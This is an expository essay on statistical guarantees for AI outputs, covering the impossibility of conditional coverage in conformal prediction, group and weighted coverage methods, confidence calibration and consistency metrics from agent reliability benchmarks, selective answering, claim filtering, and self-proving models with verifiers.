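Conditional coverage turns out to be impossible in any useful form unless we assume something about how answers depend on inputs. According to *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (2024), the original statement of this result is due to the statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, and Vovk gave a more accurate and general version. In the form that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove, it concerns any method that guarantees conditional coverage of 1 − α whatever distribution the cases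 come from. If no single input has a positive probability, as with measurements of unlimited precision, then

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every input x and every answer y

This requirement applies to every answer, including absurd ones. For a patient with a cough, the method must have at least a 95% chance of including a broken ankle among the possible diagnoses.

A hypothetical second world, almost the same as ours, shows why. In our world, cases come from a distribution P. In the other world, each case has a tiny probability ε of being an exact copy of this patient's record with the diagnosis "broken ankle", and otherwise comes from P. Since P has no chance of producing exactly this record, everyone with this record in the other world has a broken ankle. The method's guarantee applies there too, so the method must include "broken ankle" for this record at least 95% of the time.

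However, the developers can't tell which world they are in. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 999 cases from the other world has at least a 99.9% chance of containing no copy of the record, and in that case it looks just like a sample from ours. The method's behaviour can therefore differ between the two worlds by at most 0.1 percentage points, so in our world it must include "broken ankle" at least 94.9% of the time. In general,

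P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α − nε

We can make ε as small as we like without changing anything in our own world, so the bound is really 1 − α.

The expected size of a set is the sum of the probabilities of including each answer, so with ten diagnoses and 95% coverage, the sets must contain at least 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 diagnoses on average. For numerical answers, the interval must likewise cover on average at least 950 of any 1,000 units on the number line. Since the number line has no end, the expected length is infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that the interval has infinite length with a probability of at least 95%.

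A method can have exactly 95% coverage for every input while ignoring the data, by returning every possible answer with a probability of 95% and an empty set otherwise. Yet a user who sees the set knows whether it contains the truth, because the full set always does and the empty set never does. Tibshirani and colleagues show that no method with guaranteed conditional coverage can produce smaller sets on average than this one. They treat the choice of a set as a separate statistical test of each possible answer, and show that a valid test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting an answer drawn at random from all the possibilities.

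The theorem also rules out a method that gives short intervals when the data are well behaved and very long ones only when they are not, because the bound holds for every distribution without repeated inputs, including the simplest. The method has to allow for a strange exception at x that the data would never reveal, even when no exception exists.

Conditional coverage is possible under assumptions that exclude such exceptions. In the textbook example that Tibshirani and colleagues use, the average answer is a linear function of the inputs, and individual answers vary around it in a bell curve of constant width. The standard prediction interval then has exactly 95% coverage for every input. If the true relationship isn't linear, the guarantee fails, and a finite sample may not reveal the problem at the input that matters.

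### Whether text prompts escape the theorem

The theorem assumes that every input has zero probability. A prompt is a finite string of characters, so the possible prompts are countable, and every prompt that can occur has a positive probability, so the theorem, read literally, doesn't apply to language models.

Conditional coverage is achievable when the same inputs recur. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method for a finite list of inputs that sets a separate threshold for each input, using only the calibration cases with that input. A clinic whose patients choose one of twenty standard complaints could do this with at least 19 past cases for each complaint. The method would be much less useful for questions with settled answers, because if the calibration data contain the user's exact question with a verified answer, the user can look it up.

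Most long prompts are unlikely ever to occur twice, and the proof works almost as well for them. Suppose a prompt has probability p. In the second world, we keep the prompts the same and change only the correct answer to this one. A sample of n cases includes this prompt with probability at most np, so each possible answer must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α − np. For a one-in-a-million prompt, 999 calibration cases and α = 0.05, that is 94.9%. If there are ten possible answers, the set must contain at least 9.49 of them on average.

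*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) contains a general result of this kind for numerical answers. It assumes that every group of inputs with probability at least δ contains a smaller group with positive probability no greater than ε/n. Every group with probability at least δ then contains at least one input for which the interval is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α − 2√ε. If n is 999, α is 0.05 and the small groups have probability one in ten million, ε is about 0.0001 and the bound is 93%.

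So whether the theorem applies to a prompt depends on whether the prompt is common enough to appear in the calibration data. It may not apply to a frequently asked question, but it almost certainly applies to a request to review a particular contract. Researchers have also adapted conformal prediction to filter the statements in a language model's reply, and those guarantees are averages over prompts too.

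### Groups chosen in advance

The easiest way to improve on marginal coverage is to calibrate separately for each of several groups. Suppose the 999 calibration cases consist of 899 routine and 100 unusual ones. Developers can set the threshold for routine inputs at the 855th smallest score among the routine cases, and the threshold for unusual inputs at the 96th smallest among the unusual cases. Each group then has at least 95% coverage, by the same ranking argument. The unusual cases will probably get larger sets, which is appropriate because the model is worse at them.

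This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, adds only the requirement that developers define the groups without using the calibration cases. In practice, the size of the smallest group limits it. With 100 unusual calibration cases, coverage for unusual inputs could easily be anywhere from 90% to 98%, depending on the calibration sample. If a group has fewer than 19 calibration cases, its prediction sets contain every possible answer.

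Developers can also group cases by their correct answer. If they set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, at least 95% of patients who have cancer will get a set that includes cancer, however rare it is. But if a diagnosis has fewer than 19 calibration cases, the method will include it in every patient's set.

The groups in this method can't overlap, although a real question may belong to several at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, remove this restriction. For any finite collection of groups based on inputs, their method gives every group G a coverage of at least 1 − α. If the scores vary continuously, it is also at most

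1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P(G))

The upper limit matters because a method that covers too much returns larger sets than it needs to. With 20 groups, 999 calibration cases and a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the formula allows an excess of 20/100, or 20 points. This puts the upper limit above 100%, so it adds no information. With 9,999 cases the excess is at most 2 points, so coverage lies between 95% and 97%.

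Conformal prediction leaves the user with the reference class problem. It can make the coverage rate the same in every group the developers list, which removes one reason for choosing between groups. But as with published scores, the rates for two groups don't determine the rate for cases that belong to both, unless developers list that combination as a separate group. A user who knows something that the list leaves out is in the same position as the person reading Emily's risk score.

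### Every group above a certain size

To avoid choosing groups, we could ask for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however anyone defines it. Barber and colleagues point out that ordinary conformal prediction can already do this if we run it at a stricter level. Suppose δ is 10% and the prediction sets miss the right answer in at most 0.5% of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in one group containing a tenth of the population, the miss rate in that group is at most 0.5/10, or 5%. In general, marginal coverage of 1 − αδ is enough to keep the miss rate in every such group at or below α.

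This requires no new assumption, but it makes the sets larger. The table shows how much larger they become for a numerical prediction when the errors follow a bell curve with constant spread and the model predicts the average perfectly.

| Smallest group with guaranteed 95% coverage | Marginal coverage required | Minimum number of calibration cases | Width of interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
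| Whole population | 95% | 19 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 199 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 1,999 | 7.0 |
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 19,999 | 8.1 |

Bell-curve errors are a favourable case because very large errors are rare. If a model is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, raising the coverage from 95% to 99.5% could make the intervals many times wider.

The obvious objection is that this method is crude, since it widens every interval to protect groups that may not need it. But Barber and colleagues prove that nothing else does substantially better. If no input has a positive probability, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals with an average length of at least

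the minimum over c from 0 to 1 of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] × L(1 − cαδ)

Here L(t) is the shortest average length that could achieve marginal coverage t if we knew the true distribution. The constant c allows for methods that save length by sometimes returning an empty set at random. With normally distributed errors and the values in the table, the minimum is at c = 1, so the widths shown there are the shortest possible.

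The reason resembles Hu's argument that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated on every group. If no input occurs twice, we can define any group of cases by listing its inputs, even the group with the most surprising answers. A method that guarantees coverage for every large group of inputs must therefore guarantee it for this one too, so it has to include surprising answers everywhere.

Angelopoulos and colleagues note that requiring 95% coverage on all inputs except a share δ of them is essentially the same as requiring it on every input, and equally hard to meet.

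It helps to consider only some kinds of group. A patient probably cares about coverage among similar patients, not among arbitrary collections of people. Barber and colleagues consider groups such as balls. If we describe each person by d numbers, a ball contains everyone within a certain distance of some point. They measure how flexible a collection of groups is by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For balls it is d + 1. Their results assume a slightly stronger guarantee than before, one that holds for all exchangeable data and not just for independent draws. If d is at least 2n + 1, covering every sufficiently large ball requires intervals as wide as covering every group of that size. If the VC dimension is far below δn/(log n)², a version of split conformal prediction gives nearly the best intervals of its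 kind.

The second condition is hard to meet. With δ = 10%, δn/(log n)² is only about 2 for 1,000 calibration cases and about 75 for 100,000. A value of 75 could be enough for a medical model that uses a few measurements, but software often represents a passage of text by hundreds or thousands of numbers. The user would also have to believe that distance in this representation reflects the similarities that matter to whether the answer is right.

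### Weighted averages

Gibbs and colleagues see marginal and conditional coverage as the two ends of a scale. Write I for a variable that is 1 if the set contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A method has conditional coverage of exactly 1 − α at almost every input if and only if

E[f(X) × (I − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f

We can think of f as a weight on each input. If f is 1 everywhere, the condition is marginal coverage. If f is 1 for unusual questions and 0 for the rest, the condition is coverage for unusual questions. If f is the length of a document, the condition is coverage in a population where longer documents are more common, in proportion to their length. The condition can't be met for every f in practice, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a chosen class of functions.

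The method replaces the single threshold q with one that varies with the input. It uses quantile regression, which here estimates the level below which 95% of scores fall for each kind of input. The fit also includes the new case, with a trial value for its unknown score. This treats the new case like the old ones, so the exchangeability argument still works. If the class consists of weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions, coverage is at least 95% under every non-negative weighting in the class. A small random adjustment makes it exactly 95%.

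The weights can describe a user whose mix of questions differs from that in the calibration data. For this to work, questions must relate to correct answers in the same way for both, and the user's mix must match one of the weightings that developers allowed for.

The method becomes less informative as the class of functions grows. Once the class has at least n + 1 adjustable parameters, the threshold can fit any score, and the method returns every possible answer. For very rich classes, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty for complicated thresholds. Coverage is then no longer 95% for every weighting, but they can estimate it for a particular one. This estimate may be useful, because a user who learns that coverage is 88% for questions like theirs can take that into account.

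*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends weighted guarantees to overlapping groups that depend on the answers as well as the inputs, such as women over seventy who have cancer. Its bound holds with high probability for the particular calibration sample the developers drew, but it is weak for small samples. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, with 999 cases and 95% confidence, one term of the bound alone allows an error of 89 percentage points. With a million cases, that term falls to about 3 points. Actual errors may be much smaller, but a developer who wants to quote the theorem as a guarantee needs a very large sample.

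### Borrowing evidence from nearby cases

A different approach is to limit how unevenly a method fails. Lee and Ren treat the miss rate as a function that varies from place to place, and control a measure of its size called the Lᵏ norm. Let m be the miss rate in a small neighbourhood of inputs. Their method ensures that

(E[mᵏ])^(1/k) ≤ α

where the average runs over neighbourhoods. When k is 1, this limits only the ordinary average. They concentrate on k = 2, which penalises large local miss rates more heavily.

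In the running example, the miss rate is 1% on routine cases and 41% on unusual ones. The ordinary average is 5%, but if the neighbourhoods separate the two kinds of case, the L² norm is

√(0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²) = 0.13

This is well above the limit of 0.05, so the method would have to enlarge the sets for unusual cases. Limiting the L² norm to 5% also means that at most a sixteenth of neighbourhoods can have miss rates of 20% or more, compared with up to a quarter under an ordinary average of 5%.

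The guarantee is exact for finite samples and requires only that cases be independent draws from one distribution. In Lee and Ren's simulations and their test on an abalone dataset, the method also controlled miss rates for individual inputs well. Its prediction sets were about the same size as those from ordinary conformal prediction when the ordinary method already did well across inputs. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the guarantee covers averages over neighbourhoods, which somebody has to define. If a neighbourhood contains both easy and hard questions, a low average miss rate can still hide a high one for the hard questions.

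To extend a guarantee from a neighbourhood to a single input, we have to assume that nearby inputs have similar answers. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) states assumptions of this kind for methods that give nearby calibration cases more influence. The probability distribution of the answer has to change gradually as the input changes, and its density must not be too close to zero in the range that determines the prediction set. The score distributions at two inputs a distance r apart then differ by at most a constant times r^β, where β describes how smooth the change is. This rules out the isolated exception on which the impossibility proof depends.

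Smoothness isn't enough if there are too many features. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives a method for smooth problems whose error in conditional coverage shrinks roughly as

(log n / n)^(s/(2s + d))

where s measures smoothness and d is the number of features. Take s = 1 and ignore the logarithm. Halving the error then requires 8 times as much data with one feature, about 4,000 times as much with ten, and about 5 × 10³⁰ times as much with a hundred. The paper therefore keeps marginal coverage as its main guarantee, partly because marginal coverage also works for inputs with many features or no clear structure.

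Prompts usually have both problems, and the smoothness assumption is also doubtful for them. Adding the word "not" to a clause in a long contract barely changes the text but can reverse the correct answer to a question about what the contract permits. A model that overlooks the word could be right about every similar contract in the calibration data and wrong about this one.

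## Confidence scores, repeated runs and selective answering

A user often has more information than the question and the answer. Many models will give a confidence level on request. The user can also run the same prompt several times and see whether the answers match, and software can measure how much the prompt differs from questions with known results. These signals concern a single output, so they may seem to help the user judge that output in a way an average score can't.

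But a signal helps only by placing the output in a narrower class. Suppose the model in the running example labels each of its thousand answers "confident" or "unsure", with these results:

| Type of question | Right when "confident" | Right when "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 885 of 890 (99.4%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Unusual | 45 of 50 (90%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| All | 930 of 940 (98.9%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

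A user who sees "confident" can replace 95% with 98.9%. If they also notice that the question is unusual, 90% is a better figure. This is an improvement on 59%, but it is still the rate in a group. Five of the 50 confident answers to unusual questions are wrong, and the user can't tell them from the other 45 by the label. With only 50 cases, the 95% interval for the 90% rate runs from about 79% to 96%.

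A question is far from known data when few known cases are near it, so evaluators have few test cases for measuring how often the model is right on such questions. A large distance is therefore a good reason to doubt that the average applies, but it usually doesn't provide a number to use instead.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can overstate accuracy, or they can fail to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) illustrates both problems with an imaginary coding agent that looks for bugs in proposed software changes. In one version, the agent reports bugs with 90% confidence but is right only 55% of the time, so a team that automatically blocks the changes it flags holds up dozens of sound ones. In the other, its confidence matches its accuracy on average, but it gives about 70% to nearly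 every report, whether the bug is real or not.

The agent that says 90% and is right 55% of the time is badly calibrated. The agent that always says 70% lacks discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The labels in the table above give 0.89.

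Poor calibration is easier to repair than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a team has enough records to show that answers scored "90%" are right 55% of the time, it can read "90%" as 55%. Relabelling doesn't help when right and wrong answers get the same score. The constant prediction of 95% in the running example is calibrated overall, but as a confidence score it would give the user no more information than the average score.

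### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues measured these properties in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps using tools. They were tested on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and checks whether the agent leaves the booking database in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

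The protocol called for five runs of each task, plus runs with reworded instructions, altered data formats and simulated tool failures. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used this rating instead of more elaborate methods because they wanted to test a signal available to people who use these models through ordinary interfaces and can't see their internal workings.

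The study uses twelve metrics: four for consistency, three for robustness, three for predictability and two for safety. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the results, averaged over the two benchmarks. The table shows the consistency and predictability results on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Metric | What it compares | Range across 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
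|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Success or failure on repeated runs | 0.55–0.87 | 0.85 |
| Action types | Mix of actions on repeated runs | 0.77–0.90 | 0.79 |
| Action order | Sequence of actions on repeated runs | 0.58–0.78 | 0.63 |
| Resource use | Cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 | 0.74 |
| Calibration | Stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | Confidence in successes and in failures | 0.54–0.75 | 0.54 |
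| 1 minus Brier score | Confidence and outcome, task by task | 0.43–0.84 | 0.81 |

The most accurate agent succeeded on 80.0% of tasks but tied for the worst discrimination. Its calibration score of 0.80 is what an agent with the same accuracy would get by claiming to be certain every time. Such an agent would also get 0.80 on the Brier measure and 0.50 for discrimination, close to the real agent's 0.81 and 0.54. The real agent's confidence ratings were therefore almost useless to a user with one task.

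One of the main findings of Rabanser and colleagues is that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The same arithmetic complicates this finding, because an agent that is always certain becomes better calibrated whenever it becomes more accurate, even if its confidence still doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. This may explain some of the improvement in calibration, but not all of it. The best-calibrated agent had a calibration score of 0.93 with an accuracy of 74.6%, and it also had the highest discrimination score, 0.75.

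Good results on one kind of task don't guarantee good results on another. In Princeton's *Agent*, GPT-5.5 has an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose confidence ratings may be better.

In *New Paper*, their summary of an earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the objection that none of this will matter once agents are accurate enough. Perhaps people can put up with unpredictable errors from an agent that is right 99% of the time. They reply that high-stakes work without human review would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. The accuracy needed depends on how much harm an error would do, but a user who relies on high accuracy alone is still using the average and can't predict which outputs are wrong.

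### Running the model again

Outcome consistency uses the success rate p on each task. The score for a task is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over tasks. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consider two agents that both score 50% on a benchmark. One always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other has an even chance on every task, so its consistency is 0. A user of the consistent agent can learn which tasks to give it, whereas a user of the inconsistent one can't.

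Repeated runs can also distinguish the three 95% models, which single runs could not. The model with a 0.95 chance of success on every case has a consistency of 0.81. The model with a 0.99 chance on routine cases and 0.59 on unusual ones has a consistency of 0.87, and the model that either always succeeds or always fails on any given case has a consistency of 1.

These figures use the true success rates, which evaluators have to estimate. According to Princeton, the formula describes only the runs that took place, not a wider population, but users care about the next run. Small samples are often lopsided by chance, so an agent with a true 50% chance on every task would score about 0.2 on average over five runs, not 0. The published scores therefore make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An earlier version of the formula made agents look less consistent than they are, because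 it gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Its much lower scores are out of date.

Another measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on a task k times in a row. For the two agents that score 50%, the average of pass^8 over tasks is 50% for the consistent one and 0.4% for the other. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, estimate it from n runs with c successes as

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

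where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs contains no failure, so pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. They read this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But if the success rate really is 80% and runs are independent, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%.

Both calculations estimate the same quantity. If the true rate is 80% and evaluators repeat the ten-run experiment many times, the counting formula's results average to the true value, about 17%. Individual results vary widely, though, with 0% for seven successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power gives steadier results, but they are too high, averaging about 29% in the same experiment. For one set of ten runs with eight successes, the 17% from this second method seems more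 sensible than the counting formula's 2.2%. Starting from the assumption that every success rate is equally plausible also gives 17%. The 2.2% is useful as one term in an average over many tasks but is a poor forecast for a single task.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times on each combination of task and simulated customer. On checking refund eligibility, its success rate ranged from 88% (14 of 16 runs) to 94% (15 of 16), but pass^8, the estimated chance that eight runs all succeed, ranged from only 0.23 to 0.50. A single extra success therefore more than doubled the estimate.

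An agent can also be consistently wrong. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model succeeds 20.5% of the time with an outcome consistency of 0.761. Princeton's *Benchmark* reports that the least accurate agent on GAIA succeeds on 12.9% of tasks and ties for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. Most of that consistency must come from repeated failure.

Users can't compute outcome consistency for a new question because they don't know which runs succeeded. They can see only whether the answers agree. Suppose that on a certain question a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 80% of the time. If five independent runs agree, the odds are 1,024 to 1 (4⁵ to 1) that they agree on the wrong answer. If the percentages were reversed, the odds would favour the right answer just as strongly. Agreement indicates which answer the model gives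 most often, but evaluators have to use other questions to measure how often such answers are correct.

### Letting the system decline

A developer can use a signal to decide when the system should answer at all. Selective answering has two measures. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

selective risk = P(wrong | answered)

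In the running example, a system that declines the 100 unusual questions has a coverage of 90% and a selective risk of 9/900, or 1%. It is therefore 99% accurate on the questions it answers, although the underlying model hasn't changed. Declining 100 questions at random would leave the accuracy at about 95%, so the whole gain comes from discrimination. A perfect signal would let the system answer 950 questions without a mistake.

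Selective answering gives most users a better accuracy figure, but people with unusual questions get no answer. The new figure can also still average over groups of questions with different accuracy. Suppose the filter catches only 80 of the 100 unusual questions, and the model gets 12 of the other 20 right. The system then answers 920 questions and gets 903 right, or 98.2%. Someone who can tell that their question is one of those 20 should expect 60%.

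Princeton's *Methodology* describes the standard test: sort tasks by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest, and calculate the error rate at each level of coverage. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models could modestly raise their accuracy on GAIA by declining the tasks they were least confident about. On τ-bench, most did no better than if they had declined tasks at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. GPT-5.2 is typical, with a calibration score of 0.728 but an AUROC of only 0.567 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

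GPT-5.5 fits this pattern less well, since Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives it an AUROC of 0.720. But the agent was 79.5% accurate on just 26 tasks, so its AUROC depends on how it rated itself on a few failed tasks. Developers who set a threshold using so few failures could easily choose one that works only on the test.

### Picking outputs after seeing them

Users also select among outputs, often without noticing. Suppose an AI system produces 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If false claims always look more surprising than true ones, a journalist who picks the most surprising of the 20 will pick a false one 64% of the time. The 95% figure applies to a claim picked at random, not to one picked for being surprising.

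Selection can break a conformal guarantee in the same way. If a doctor acts only on sets with a single diagnosis, the 95% guarantee no longer applies, because cases selected for their output are not exchangeable with unselected calibration cases. In the earlier example, such sets were right 90% of the time.

Selection-aware methods apply the same selection rule to the calibration cases, so that they are again comparable to the new case. Suppose the doctor will act only when the model gives its top diagnosis a probability above 80%, and 400 of the 999 calibration cases meet this condition. Developers can set the threshold from those 400 alone, at the 381st smallest score. A new case that meets the condition is exchangeable with them, so at least 95% of the sets that the doctor acts on will contain the right diagnosis.

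This is harder if selection depends on other cases, as when a hospital reviews the ten most confident diagnoses out of a hundred. In 2024 the statisticians Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren published a general solution. Their method swaps each calibration case with the selected new case and checks whether the hospital's rule would then have selected the calibration case instead. It sets the threshold using only the cases that pass. This leaves a smaller calibration sample, which can make the sets larger.

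Developers can apply such a method only if they know the selection rule. The journalist who picks a claim because it looks interesting has no rule that a program could run on a thousand old claims. The guarantee is also still an average, but now only over the cases the rule would select.

### Removing claims from a long reply

A long reply may contain many claims, some true and some false, so a set of possible answers isn't much use. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to this problem by removing doubtful claims until those that remain are all correct at a chosen rate. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, describe a procedure of this kind. With 999 calibration replies and a target of 95%, it works as follows:

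1. Split each calibration reply into separate claims and check whether each is true.
2. Give every claim an uncertainty score, for example from the probabilities the model gave to its words.
3. For each reply, find how high a cutoff on uncertainty could go before it let in a false claim.
4. Sort these 999 cutoffs from largest to smallest and take the 950th.
5. In a new reply, delete every claim whose uncertainty is above that cutoff.

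Suppose a reply says that Paris is the capital of France and that it was founded in the third century BC. If the claims have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.7, a cutoff of 0.4 keeps the first and removes the second. By the usual ranking argument, at least 95% of replies edited this way will contain no false claim if the new prompt is exchangeable with the old ones.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that anything useful is left, because an empty reply also contains no false claims. How much is left depends on how well the uncertainty score picks out false claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared six scores using a measure on which a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets roughly the share of claims that are false. For Mistral 7B, the random ranking got 0.189 and the best score got 0.360. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 0.138 and 0.238. If 19% of claims are false and errors are independent,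 a reply with ten claims has a 12% chance of being entirely true. Most such replies would therefore need deletions, and with a weak score the method will have to delete many true claims along with the false ones.

As with other marginal guarantees, the rate for one kind of prompt can differ from the overall rate. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one cutoff on questions about inventions and landmarks together. Edited replies met the target rate of full correctness overall, but those about inventions were fully correct more often than the target and those about landmarks less often.

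*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) found the same problem in a simulation with 10,000 calibration prompts and ten levels of difficulty. The target miss rate was 10%, but a single cutoff exceeded it on hard prompts and stayed below it on easy ones.

Both groups try to correct this by varying the cutoff with the prompt. Rubashevskii and colleagues convert each prompt into 32 numbers and train a small neural network to predict a suitable cutoff from them. They then use separate calibration data to find one multiplier for all the predictions. If the network predicts 0.6 for a question about an invention and 0.3 for one about a landmark, and the multiplier is 0.9, the final cutoffs are 0.54 and 0.27.

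They tested the method on eight categories with 300 replies each, using 30% of the data to train the network, 40% to calibrate and 30% to test. In the experiment with inventions and landmarks, the method brought both categories closer to the target. But the formal guarantee is still the marginal one, and it relies on GPT-4o's labels for whether each claim is true, so a false claim that GPT-4o marked as true counts as a success.

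Ye and colleagues address a different task, selecting a set of answers that includes at least one correct answer. Their method samples several complete answers to a prompt, scores them with a separate verifier, and keeps those that pass a cutoff adapted to the prompt. It uses the weighted averages of Gibbs and colleagues to guarantee that the set includes a correct answer at the chosen rate, under every non-negative weighting of prompts in a chosen class. In the simulation, its miss rate stayed close to 10% at all ten levels of difficulty.

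They also offer a version that, with high probability over the calibration sample, certifies the particular cutoff rule the developers deploy. They call this guarantee conditional, but it is conditional on the calibration data and still averages over prompts. Even when a set contains a correct answer, the user still has to decide which answer to trust, and the guarantee doesn't cover how often the most convincing one will be right.

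## Outputs that can be checked one at a time

Some answers are easy to check. If a model answers that the square root of 1,522,756 is 1,234, the user can multiply 1,234 by itself to confirm it. After that, it makes no difference whether the model gets 95% of such questions right or 5%. A certificate is evidence, attached to one output, that a checker can verify without relying on the system's average accuracy. In this example, the answer is its own certificate, but a model can also supply one separately, such as a proof of a theorem.

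The user still has to trust the check. But a good check works equally well on every question, whereas the meaning of a confidence score depends on how often earlier answers with that score were right.

### Completeness and soundness

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but he wants to know whether this answer is right. They propose self-proving models, which give an answer and then try to prove it to a verifier. The verifier is a program that people have written and analysed for one kind of question. It receives the question and the answer, may put further queries to the model, and then accepts or rejects. It must have two properties:

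- **Completeness:** for every question, some prover can get the verifier to accept the right answer every time.
- **Soundness:** for every question and every wrong answer, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever the prover does.

The soundness error, s, is an upper bound on the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. That probability comes from random choices made during the check, not from sampling questions from a population. The bound therefore holds for unusual questions as well as routine ones, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's code.

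A model's verifiability is still an average. Amit and colleagues define it as the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a question drawn from a given population. A model with 96% verifiability might fail to prove any answer to the question Bob cares about, though Bob would at least know that he had no proof. Completeness requires only that some prover, not necessarily this model, could succeed.

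### A worked example

Their test case is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159 the answer is 53. The certificate is a pair of whole numbers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier checks two things:

1. 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.
2. 53 divides both 212 and 159.

The second check shows that 53 divides both 212 and 159. The first check shows that 53 is a sum of multiples of those two numbers, so any number that divides both also divides 53 and can't be larger than 53.

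Both checks are necessary. The number 1 divides 212 and 159, but no certificate exists for it, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The pair 2 and −2 gives 106, which doesn't divide 159. No wrong answer can pass both checks, so s is 0.

Amit and colleagues trained small neural networks on this task and tested them on 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000. An ordinary network gave the right divisor 99.8% of the time but no proofs. A network that learned from examples of accepted proofs was right 98.8% of the time and proved 60.3% of its answers. Rewarding it for accepted proofs raised the share of answers it proved to 78.3%. Training on the intermediate steps of the calculation produced the most proofs, with 96.0% of answers proved and 98.6% right.

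A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong. The network with proofs for 60.3% of its answers got only 1.2% of all its answers wrong. About 97% of its unproved answers were right, compared with 98.8% of its answers overall.

### How often an accepted answer is wrong

Soundness limits how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer. A user who sees "accepted" wants to know how often an accepted answer is wrong, which is a different probability. Write w for the share of the model's answers that are wrong and a for the share that the verifier accepts. Then

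P(wrong | accepted) = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong) / P(accepted) ≤ w × s / a

In the running example, w is 0.05. If s is 0.01 and the verifier accepts 90% of answers, at most 0.05 × 0.01/0.9, or about one in 1,800, of the accepted answers are wrong. For unusual questions, w is 0.41. If the verifier accepts half of those answers, the limit is about one in 120. The user again has to choose a reference class, because w and the acceptance rate a depend on it. In a class where the model is always wrong, the verifier accepts at most 1% of answers, but every answer it accepts is wrong.

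This problem disappears when s is 0 and is minor when s is very small. Suppose a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, M and N, and returns Q as their product. In a test devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds, the verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether M(Nr) = Qr. If Q is wrong, the two sides differ at least half of the time, so twenty independent checks reduce s to at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Even if the model is wrong 99% of the time and the verifier accepts only 1% of its answers, at most about one accepted answer in 10,000 is wrong.

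Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose answer fails the check can ask the model again, but retrying increases the risk of accepting a wrong answer. If s is 1%, a model that is always wrong on some question has up to a 39% chance of getting a wrong answer accepted within 50 independent attempts.

### What different checks establish

| Evidence | What passing establishes | What remains open |
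|---|---|---|
| Pair of numbers for a common divisor | The answer is the greatest common divisor | Whether the user entered the right numbers |
| Proof checked in Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
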